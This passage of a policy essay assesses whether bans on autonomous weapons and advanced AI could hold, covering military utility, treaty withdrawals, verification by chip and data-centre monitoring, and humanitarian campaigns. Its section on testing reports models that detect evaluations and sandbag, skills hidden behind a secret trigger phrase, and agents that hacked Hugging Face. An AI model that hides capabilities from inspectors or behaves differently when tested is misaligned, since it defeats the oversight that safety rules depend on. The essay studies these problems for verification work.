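AI-assisted drones still make many mistakes. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests they regularly missed targets that good human pilots could see. A model trained mostly on summer footage can make errors in snow. Detection becomes unreliable when a target fills only a few pixels, and the good thermal cameras that would help are expensive for a drone that is used only once. After the attack on their bomber bases, the Russians repainted aircraft and put tyres on them so that the aircraft would no longer match the images stored in a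 drone.

False alarms are a different problem, and they may matter more for whether commanders trust the weapon. Suppose a drone looks at 1,000 vehicles on the roads behind a front, ten of which are military. If it recognises 80 percent of the military vehicles and mistakes 2 percent of the civilian ones for targets, it will pick out eight military vehicles and about twenty civilian ones. These numbers are invented, but even a low error rate produces many mistakes when real targets are rare. The same drone would make far fewer of these mistakes over a stretch of front that civilians have left.

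Several people told Euromaidan Press that they worried about drones attacking their own side. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and outsiders know little about how accurate such weapons will be in future. The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* reports that none of the technical experts at a 2025 symposium on weapons law would say how accurate autonomous weapons should be even ten to fifteen years later.

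These errors explain why armies still have people choose most targets. The jump in Ukraine from 10–20 to 70–80 percent comes mostly from navigation and terminal guidance, which a narrow ban could allow. An army that accepted a rule against machines choosing human targets would give up only the extra gain from independent attack, which still looks modest.

The military utility of autonomous weapons will probably grow. Target recognition is improving, and terminal guidance alone is useless if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation that supports a ban, concedes that few states are prepared to prohibit capabilities they increasingly see as "the future of warfare". Governments seem to judge autonomous weapons by what they expect them to do in ten years, and by that standard the weapons' utility is high.

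### The landmine treaty and the return of a threat

The withdrawals from the 1997 landmine treaty are a useful test of the predictor, because the danger changed while the weapon hardly did. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia or its exclave of Kaliningrad, had left by early 2026, after giving the six months' notice the treaty requires. Ukraine, already at war, said it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

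Finland, the clearest case, stayed out of the treaty for more than a decade because it relied on mines to defend a very long border with a small army. It joined in 2012, when war with Russia seemed remote, and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. Ten years later, it wanted to be able to use mines again.

The war in Ukraine had also provided new evidence about what mines can do. In 2023 deep Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive and left its vehicles exposed to artillery and drones. The treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, so a member state could still lay them. But anti-tank mines are fairly easy to clear by hand unless anti-personnel mines protect them, so they do not fully substitute for the banned anti-personnel mines.

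*The Law and LAWS*, by the US Army lawyer Bryan Jack, takes the withdrawals as proof that a weapon's utility can overrule humanitarian limits. That is broadly right, though it is more accurate to say that the mines' utility returned than that it overruled the treaty. Mines were always useful against an invading army, and the withdrawing states again faced the prospect of invasion, by a country that was using mines itself.

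Norway complicates this reading. It also borders Russia but declined to follow the others, though its border is much shorter than Finland's. The withdrawals were also partly a message. The Polish and Baltic defence ministers said they wanted to show that their countries would use every necessary measure to defend themselves, and a government can want to show that without expecting the mines to make much difference.

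More than 150 states remain in the treaty, but most of them don't expect an invasion, so their membership is little evidence of how the ban would hold up if they did. Similarly, states that negotiate a preemptive ban in a calm period will tend to underestimate the weapon's utility, and some may leave when a threat appears.

### Whether advanced AI is an advantage

Many people who doubt that a ban on AI capabilities could hold point first to how much military advantage AI could offer. A better missile helps with one kind of task, but a sufficiently capable AI system could help with nearly all of them, including intelligence, hacking, logistics, weapons design and running the economy that funds the military. Tsvok expects a "war of operating systems" in which the side whose system has more data and understands it better gains the advantage. If AI also speeds up the development of better AI,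 a small lead could become a large one. On this view, AI offers more than any earlier technology, and a state that gave it up would take a greater risk than any party to Protocol IV did.

How much military advantage states would give up depends on what the ban covers. If it covered only superintelligence, armies could keep the AI tools they already had and would give up only the further advantage superintelligence would bring. That advantage might still be enormous, but it is smaller than the value of AI as a whole. It also shrinks if rivals can copy a new system within months, because a government gains less from a brief lead than from a permanent one.

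Supporters of a ban make the more basic objection that a system its owner cannot control has negative utility, because it may act against the owner as readily as against the enemy. They usually compare it to a contagious pathogen, which an army can't stop from spreading back to its own population. MIRI's draft treaty rests on an extreme version of this argument, in which the weapon kills everyone and so is of no use to whoever builds it.

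The history of biological weapons only partly supports this argument. The United States renounced them in 1969, partly because its officials thought the weapons added little to nuclear and conventional forces, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which included smallpox and plague. Its leaders evidently thought that distance, vaccines or timing would protect their own side. So the danger a weapon poses to its owner does not deter every government from building it, especially one that believes it can control that danger.

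The risk of losing control may be harder to judge for AI than for a disease. Doctors knew smallpox was contagious long before anyone put it in a warhead. A developer might not learn that it can't control a model until the model is running, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently afterwards. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face show that control of current systems sometimes fails, but not that it will fail with much more capable ones or that better methods couldn't prevent it.

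The two sides can agree on how powerful the technology will be but disagree about whether its builders will be able to control it. Suppose a government values being the only one with a controlled superintelligence at +1, a catastrophic loss of control at −9, and doing without the system at 0. If the chance of keeping control is *p*, building it is worth *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 90 percent. An official who puts the chance at 95 percent will want to build, and one who puts it at 80 percent will not, even if they agree on the values and the system's power.

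The result changes when there is a rival. Suppose control has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, the rival will build the system regardless, and being the side without it is worth −1. The outcomes are then as follows, where 0 is the value of a world in which both governments have a controlled system or neither does.

| What the government does | What the rival does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
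| Abstains | Abstains | 0 |
| Builds | Abstains | −1.0 |
| Abstains | Builds | −2.6 |
| Builds | Builds, and the two systems fail together or not at all | −1.8 |
| Builds | Builds, and each system may fail independently | −3.2 |

A government that expects its rival to build may therefore build too, even though it thinks the project is a bad bet. This holds only if its own project adds little to the total danger. If each system could fail independently, a second one adds to the danger, and the government does better to abstain even when its rival builds. The values are arbitrary, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would deserve a much larger negative number. But with these values both governments do best if neither builds, so each would gain from a ban if it could trust the other to comply.

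American officials have mostly talked as if competition in AI mattered more than its risks. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In an interview that May, he worried that China might not pause if the United States did. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for American dominance in AI. But it also acknowledged that developers poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced models, which makes the models hard to rely on in defence, and called for research on controlling them.

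Chinese officials have put more emphasis on control. A Chinese government initiative of October 2023 said that AI should always remain under human control. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that can't safely accelerate without working brakes, and warned against unrestrained competition between countries. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for safe, reliable and controllable AI, while also urging faster development and more self-reliance.

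These officials treated control as a problem to solve while development continues, and none said it was impossible. This implies that they expected advanced AI to have positive utility. The Chinese statements may also have been partly tactical, since a country with less access to advanced chips gains if the leader slows down. By the logic of the pathogen comparison, both governments would have to become much more pessimistic about control before a ban served their military interests. A serious accident might change their minds, but neither government has said publicly what evidence would.

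## Verifiability

Two rivals that would both gain from a ban may still reject it if neither can tell whether the other is complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. Enforcement is what the parties do about a government that breaks them. Good verification does not guarantee enforcement. In 1915 the troops at Ypres knew at once that Germany was using chlorine, but Britain eventually responded by using it too.

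Verification can also work without proving a violation. A government with something to hide may turn inspectors away, and Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation other states can presume from this that it is cheating. A treaty can also make the refusal a breach. This doesn't work well when honest governments also have good reasons to refuse, as they often do.

### What else inspectors learn

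The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals keep paying for weapons, even when an agreement could spare them the expense, because of a trade-off in monitoring. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but not so much that it becomes easier to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles also learns where the base keeps its legal ones and how it guards them.

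If a rival needs more access to be reassured than the inspected state can safely allow, the two cannot agree on a ban, even if both would prefer one they could trust. The American objection to seabed inspections, which would have exposed listening devices, fits this pattern.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing UN inspectors for years. It had some reason to fear them, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence services had used the inspections to spy. But a government that plans to cheat will also complain about spies, so other countries can't infer its motive from the complaint alone.

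Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply similar reasoning to technology with both civilian and military uses. They consider how easily an outsider can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy have integrated the technology. If the versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely, and if the technology is everywhere, close examination exposes much that is unrelated to the ban. The prospects for a ban are worst when both are true, because light monitoring misses violations and heavy monitoring reveals too much. Missile silos were distinctive and had no civilian use, so in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could limit them and rely on satellites to check.

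### How much delay a ban can survive

A simple repeated game shows how the speed of detection and the temptation to cheat jointly affect whether a ban holds. Two states are under a ban for many years. Each receives a payoff *R* in a year when both comply. A state that cheats undetected receives a larger payoff *T* that year. After *k* years the other state discovers the cheating, the ban collapses, and both receive a payoff *P*, smaller than *R*, every year from then on. A discount factor *d* measures how much a state cares about the future. At *d* = 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 percent of the same gain now.

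Permanent restraint is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings *T* for *k* years and *P* afterwards, which adds up to [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *P* *d*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*). Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating if

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

For *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the table gives the longest detection delay that still leaves a state with no reason to cheat.

| Payoff from undetected cheating (*T*) | (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) | Longest delay if *d* = 0.9 | Longest delay if *d* = 0.8 |
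|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Any | Any |
| 4 | 0.33 | 10 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 21 | 0.90 | 1 year | None |

If a government gains nothing by cheating, a ban needs no verification. If the temptation to cheat, *T*, is small, detecting a violation after ten years is soon enough to deter a patient government. But when *T* is above 21, even detection after one year won't deter it. Impatience also makes a government harder to deter, and a government may be impatient because it expects to lose power soon or expects the ban to fail.

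In practice, detection is partly luck. Suppose *d* is 0.9 and inspectors have the same chance of catching the cheat every year. If *T* is 4, a chance of about 6 percent is enough to deter cheating, but if *T* is 10, they need about 39 percent.

The model leaves out false alarms, but a government that misreads an ambiguous signal could end a ban nobody has broken. It also assumes that the other side will respond to a violation. Responding may harm the responder more than the violation did, and in a treaty with a hundred parties, each may wait for someone else to act.

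Its most serious omission is the case where cheating gives a state such a decisive advantage that it can disarm its rivals by the time they find out, and so never faces the punishment *P*. In that case, the detection delay plus the time the others need to respond must be shorter than the time the cheat needs to finish. If a secret project takes two years and an effective response takes one, detection after eighteen months is too late, however patient the states are. Supporters and critics of a superintelligence ban often have this case in mind.

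### Laser factories and the Soviet germ programme

The draft sent to the Vienna conference in 1995 included a ban on producing blinding lasers, in brackets, but four states objected that it would require verification. Doswald-Beck reports that Hoffmann, the committee's chairman, agreed that a production ban would certainly need intrusive checks and doubted that it belonged in the protocol. The ban's supporters got only a note in the committee's report about raising it again at a later review conference. The conference's final declaration recognised the need for a "total prohibition" of the weapons, but no production ban has followed.

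Hoffmann was right that inspections would have been intrusive. A factory that makes rangefinders can use much of the same equipment to make a laser weapon, and since Article 1 depends on what the designers intended, inspectors would have needed their design files. Those files would also have helped a rival defeat legal lasers. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, blinding lasers were a poor candidate for inspection because they were hard to distinguish from other military lasers, which armies used widely.

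But states can ban production without inspections, as they had done for biological weapons. The protocol that the conference adopted bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers with no verification, not even the duty to consult that Austria proposed and India strongly supported. An unverified ban on production would have been weak, but probably not much weaker than this. Armies stood to gain little from blinding lasers, so *T* was close to *R* and slow detection did not matter much.

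The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a ban has no verification and a government thinks it has more to gain by breaking it. The convention entered into force in 1975 and bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. By 1975 the Soviet Union, one of the three states that held the treaty's official documents, had already begun to set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked on weapons in laboratories that also did real medical research.

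In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States said the following year that it suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but some Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and without inspections nobody could establish the cause. Firm evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

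By then the programme had run for more than fourteen years under the treaty. With one-year periods and *d* = 0.9, that is too long for the model's ban to survive even at *T* = 4. Detection also led to very little punishment. The United States had given up its own biological weapons and did not want to rebuild them. After Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments raised the matter privately, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev. The convention therefore failed on enforcement as well as verification. Some Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating, a suspicion that inspections might have removed.

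Later attempts to add inspections faced the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years amid disputes over access to military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the convention, arguing that inspections would put defence and commercial secrets at risk and still not catch a determined cheat.

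### Telling whether a drone is autonomous

A drone with terminal guidance already carries a camera, a processor and software that can follow a truck. A technician may only have to load a different program to let it find a truck on its own. A legal drone and an illegal one can therefore come off the same production line and look identical, and the legal one can become illegal the day after an inspection. Armies also use such drones widely and build them largely from commercial electronics. This is close to the worst case by both of Vaynman and Volpe's measures.

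In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed that states keep a record of every attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. Each state would keep its records private but deposit a hash of each one with a treaty body. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the record, and an altered record would produce a completely different one. If another government later complained about an attack, the state would open the record, and the treaty body would check it against the hash.

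This is a sensible answer to the trade-off, because an army reveals its tactics only in attacks that someone challenges. A treaty body would also need to read relatively few records. If 1 percent of attacks broke the rule, a random sample of 300 records would have about a 95 percent chance of including a violation.

But a hash shows only that nobody has changed the record since the deposit. The record could have been false from the start, because a program that can choose a target can also write an entry saying that a person chose it. An army could also leave some attacks out. The treaty body would then depend on the victims to report strikes that match no record, which might work for a single missile but would be very difficult in a war with thousands of drone attacks a day. The method is weakest when jamming has cut the link, which is also when autonomy is most useful, because the only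 record of the last seconds is then aboard the drone, and the explosion usually destroys it.

Captured drones are probably better evidence. Some fail to explode, and engineers can read the software from their memory chips. Under a rule based on capability, such as the CCW experts' definition, it would be enough to show that the program could search for and attack targets. But encryption or a program that erases itself could stop engineers from reading the software, and the owner could say that the enemy had planted it.

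A narrower ban on weapons that target people would have a similar problem. Inspectors might find that a captured drone's software can recognise a human figure, but a drone also needs that ability to keep following a soldier whom an operator has already chosen. Inspectors would have to find the part of the program that chooses targets, and a state could change that part in the next update.

### Monitoring chips and data centres

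AI software is even easier to copy and change than drone software, but training a large model takes equipment that is hard to hide. Most plans for verifying an AI ban therefore start with the chips. Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the American think tank RAND, divide verification into four tasks. A verifier must confirm that a company trained its declared models the way it says it did, that those models have the required properties, that its known data centres did no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres.

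A verifier can check a declared training run by repeating a small part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and deposits a hash of each. Later the verifier picks an interval at random and reruns it with the declared code and data, on computers that both sides trust. If the result matches the next saved copy, the developer was probably telling the truth about that interval. Power meters can help the verifier judge whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. If a cluster drew full power for 90 days but the developer declared only 60 days of training, the developer would need to account for the other 30.

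Other methods monitor or limit the connections between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and time-stamping all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the owner can later show that its declared jobs produced that traffic. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also slow the links between chips. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange data, whereas finished models can usually run on much slower links. A speed limit could therefore prevent training while still letting companies run finished models for their customers.

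Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features in the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

They think states could eventually be confident in such a system, but say governments will probably be able to get round the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Pasechnik's defection is encouraging because it shows that an insider can expose a secret programme, but it came after fourteen years, and a secret AI project might need a much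 smaller staff than Biopreparat did.

Checks on cooperative companies are also still rough. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing by purpose, so that outsiders can see how much goes into making models more capable. They concede that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. A company with a million H100s that misreported 6 percent of them could hide 60,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company. These evaluators may notice what a log omits, but they need the company's invitation, and a government running a secret project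 would not invite them.

The hardest part of verifying an AI agreement is finding hidden data centres that use existing, undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that this part would fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing. They think states could keep control of chips already under inspection, since inspectors can cut the power to the whole building as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to follow because few companies are involved in making them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

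Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A thousand H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in a month, so a data centre about a tenth of that size could violate the limit. The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and the research group Epoch AI has used public sources to locate the data centres that hold 15 percent of them. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could surely find more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. But a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would contain only one in every 2,000 of the world's total, so a register of chips would have to be nearly complete to rule one out.

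For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of hoping to find rogue data centres. The sooner a government starts, the fewer untracked chips it will have to look for later. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only detection, not the legal and political obstacles or how governments should respond to violations. Their conclusions also do not cover ordinary graphics cards, which people can use for AI.

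### What a fixed compute limit misses

All of this assumes that dangerous models will need a great deal of computing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) casts some doubt on that. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records. California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26, so a ban with the same threshold would not have covered most of the models Anthropic released that year.

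On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That is a fair point, and a limit of 10^26 might still have stopped those models. The point matters less for a limit that stays the same for years, because the compute a given ability requires keeps falling.

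*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient every year, or 36 times over two years. After two years, a developer who stayed just under a limit of 10^26 operations could train a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 today. Regulators would have to halve the limit about every four and a half months to keep its effect constant. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, but after two years it would allow models that today take 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which may be more than some of the 2026 Claude models used.

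The table covers a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today and assumes that a developer wants to train it secretly in 100 days. It also assumes that each H100 runs at 40 percent of its peak and needs about a kilowatt, including cooling.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 4.8 megawatts |
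| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 0.8 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 0.13 megawatts |

After about seven months, the project's power use drops below 10 megawatts, the minimum that satellites can reliably spot. After two years, the project would fit in part of an ordinary office building. Newer chips would make it smaller still.

A ban might slow this trend, since the estimate comes from years in which companies could experiment freely with large clusters. MIRI's treaty would ban the relevant research for this reason, but that ban would also have to be verified. This is hard because researchers need far fewer chips to test an idea than to train a large model, and much of their work is thinking. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify a research ban, from looking for secret projects to monitoring organisations that have declared risky work. It ranks them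 by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, so the list is mainly a guide to which methods are worth developing.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which would take better algorithms into account. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before later stages teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. A more efficient training method lowers the loss even with the same amount of computing. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures in November 2026 and admitted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Companies that publish these figures face the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe for states.

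Kaplan replied, citing Anthropic's figures, that loss does not reflect what happens later in training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 to o3's 149. Limiting loss alone could push developers to put more effort into the later stages of training, which Kaplan thinks might make models less safe. Anthropic therefore prefers to combine several measures, including tests of what the finished model can do.

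### Testing models that suspect a test

Testing a model for a banned capability is the most direct way to check compliance, but the result depends on the model doing its best. Developers have growing reason to doubt that it will. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies, such as a simulated tool returning unrealistic data, can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

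OpenAI was describing checks on a model's behavior, not its capabilities. For a capability ban, the concern is that a model that suspects it is being tested could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

A hypothetical example shows how much this would matter. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a banned skill, and their test reveals the skill 90 percent of the time if the model tries. If the test finds no sign of the skill, the chance that the model has it falls to about 2 percent. But if models with the skill hide it in half of all tests, the chance falls only to about 12 percent. For a dangerous skill, a state might accept a 2 percent chance but not a 12 percent one.

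Inspectors could also watch how the model works on the test. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read this for signs of sandbagging. But this is getting harder because several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the skills involved in AI research are also becoming harder to measure, even for evaluators whom developers want to help. Inspectors would have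 to measure these skills to enforce a ban on self-improving AI.

Inspectors under a treaty would have a harder job, because the developer might also be hiding what the model can do. A developer can train a model to hide a skill unless the user enters a secret phrase, and inspectors who don't know the phrase may never see the skill. The best available remedy is to train the model briefly on examples of the banned task, which will usually bring out a skill it already has, whether the model or its developer was hiding it.

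For these checks, inspectors need to be able to change the model's parameters, and anyone who can copy those parameters can steal the model. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on small clusters that both sides guard, with only the results leaving the building. They list these clusters among the things states still have to build.

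## Humanitarian framing

Humanitarian framing draws attention to the people a weapon would hurt, in an attempt to give governments a reason to want a ban. Inspections do not provide that reason, though they can show a government that its rivals are keeping a ban.

A humanitarian argument against a weapon differs from a security or rights argument against the same weapon. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because they might kill civilians by mistake is making a humanitarian argument, which a more accurate weapon would answer. Someone who fears that such weapons could start an arms race or an accidental war is making a security argument, which limits on both sides could answer even if the remaining weapons were as cruel as before. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill anyone is arguing from rights or dignity, and neither better accuracy nor limits on both sides would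 satisfy them.

Humanitarian campaigns rely on making a weapon shameful to keep. For that to happen, people have to be able to picture the harm, connect it to one particular weapon, and believe that armies could do without that weapon and not lose much. A government that insists on keeping it then loses votes, allies or reputation. Any of these steps can fail. Ordinary bullets cause terrible wounds, for example, but hardly anyone thinks an army could do without them. A government that controls its press and has few allies may also have little to lose from being shamed.

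### The medical evidence and the men of 1918

The campaign against blinding lasers could cite almost no victims. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported that the ICRC regarded an American soldier who lost sight in one eye in the Gulf War as one of the first known victims of such a weapon. Even that case was uncertain, because the flash he saw may have come from an ordinary rangefinder.

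The ICRC relied on medical evidence instead. In a question-and-answer paper written before the Vienna conference, it conceded that surgeons could sometimes help if the beam had damaged only the edge of the retina. But they would have to operate within about 48 hours, with sophisticated equipment in a sterile theatre. Few armies have such facilities near a front.

The paper also argued that blindness is worse than most war wounds. It stated that people get 80 to 90 percent of their sensory stimulation through sight, a figure that is often quoted but hard to measure. According to Peters, experts at the ICRC's April 1991 meeting added that sight organises the other senses and lets people orient themselves. Amputees can use artificial legs, but no artificial eye could restore a blinded soldier's sight. Sudden blindness also often brings severe depression.

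Robin Coupland, an ICRC surgeon, tried to base such comparisons on the records of more than 17,000 wounded patients in the organisation's hospitals. His paper, hosted online by the doctors' group IPPNW (2023), proposes measuring a weapon's effects by how many people it kills, how long survivors stay in hospital, how many operations and units of blood they need, and how disabled they remain. A blinding laser would seem mild by most of these measures, despite the severe disability it causes. Coupland presented the work in March 1996, five months after states had adopted the ban, so it can't have persuaded them. He also acknowledged that states had banned exploding bullets and poison gas without such analysis, simply because they thought them horrific.

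The ICRC's most effective tool was probably a picture of soldiers blinded by chemical weapons in the First World War. It appeared on the cover of *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, an eight-page brochure that the ICRC published in September 1994 because its book of expert findings was too long for a campaign. The brochure described the lasers under development and appealed to readers not to wait for "a flood of blinded soldiers or civilians", in Doswald-Beck's summary. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and the Blinded Veterans Association were among the groups that joined the ICRC's call for a ban.

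The photograph was misleading as a medical comparison, because most soldiers blinded by gas in that war recovered their sight within weeks. But it addressed the problem that had stopped Sweden's efforts in the 1980s, when diplomats dismissed laser weapons as science fiction. Lasers were unfamiliar weapons, but everyone could imagine being blind, and the photograph gave the campaign victims to show, from a war that people already regarded as barbaric.

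### Better blind than dead

American delegates at the review conference repeatedly argued that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill him. The argument assumes that everyone a laser blinds would otherwise have died. Peters replies that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties. According to the ICRC's paper, 60 percent of war casualties survive and recover fully.

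Taken together, these figures imply that of 100 soldiers wounded by ordinary weapons, about 25 die, 60 recover and 15 live with a lasting injury. If lasers permanently blinded the same 100 soldiers, the comparison would be between 25 deaths plus 15 lasting injuries and 100 cases of blindness. Suppose that being blinded is *b* times as bad as being killed, and that the other lasting injuries are as bad as blindness. The lasers then do more harm if

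100*b* > 25 + 15*b*

which is true whenever *b* is above about 0.29. Someone who thinks death is three times as bad as blindness should therefore still prefer the ordinary weapons.

This calculation is rough, since the percentages come from different sources and not every laser hit would blind someone for life. It also assumes that lasers would replace other weapons. The ICRC expected armies to use both, since a blinded soldier can't defend himself and an attacker who is unsure of a hit will probably shoot as well. In that case, the same number of people would die and more of the survivors would be blind.

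The fullest legal case against the ICRC came from Burrus Carnahan, a retired US Air Force lawyer who had reviewed the legality of weapons. In *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, Carnahan (1996) objected to the ICRC's claim in May 1995 that existing law already prohibited blinding as a method of warfare. His best example of blinding with a clear military purpose is an attack on a sniper. Injuring the sniper's sighting eye removes the threat at once, but a sniper with a wounded leg may keep shooting, and the enemy then has to wound him again or kill him. Carnahan concluded that the leg wound is more likely to cause unnecessary suffering.

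That argument is persuasive about the moment of combat, but it leaves out the rest of the sniper's life. Peters argues that the law lets an army put soldiers out of action for the duration of a war but not deliberately disable them for life. Carnahan also offered a much weaker defense of the weapon that states banned. He called laser rifles designed to blind the naked eye the "most questionable" kind, and his strongest examples involve aiming lasers at gunsights and other optics, a use that Protocol IV arguably allows.

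The dispute resurfaced after the US Navy put a laser weapon on the USS Ponce. Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* points out that the law lets a navy burn enemy sailors to death with a laser but forbids lasers designed to blind them. It also criticizes the ICRC's statement that blindness leaves a person "virtually unable to work or to function independently". The criticism is fair, because the statement insults blind people who have jobs and run their own lives. But the World Blind Union supported the ban, so people can evidently oppose deliberate blinding without having a low opinion of blind people's lives.

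The essay's other objection is that a ban based on an injury being incurable may become outdated as medicine improves. In a trial published in October 2025, a retinal implant let most participants read letters again after they had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. It did not restore normal sight, and a soldier would still have to live with the injury for months or years before getting an implant. If a cure arrives, Protocol IV will partly adjust to it, since Article 4 defines blindness as irreversible and uncorrectable.

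### A wound that looks like any other

According to Rosert and Sauer (2019) in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, campaigners against autonomous weapons reused an argument that had worked against landmines and cluster bombs. Opponents of landmines had said that mines can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Opponents of cluster bombs then compared unexploded bomblets to mines. When Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in 2011, its main question was whether they were "inherently indiscriminate", and danger to civilians has been the campaign's most prominent theme since.

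Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists who support a ban, think this argument fits autonomous weapons badly. The deeper problem, in their view, is that a machine makes the decision to kill, whoever the victim is. That also makes the harm hard to show. Mines leave a recognisable injury, and photographs of people who had lost a leg greatly helped the campaign against them. But an autonomous drone can carry the same explosive as a piloted one, so neither a surgeon examining the wound nor anyone looking at a photograph could tell which had caused it.

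Rosert and Sauer see two further weaknesses in an argument from error. It could stop holding if engineers one day build a weapon that distinguishes civilians from soldiers well enough. It also implies that killing soldiers with autonomous weapons is acceptable, and that armies may use them in places with few civilians, such as the high seas.

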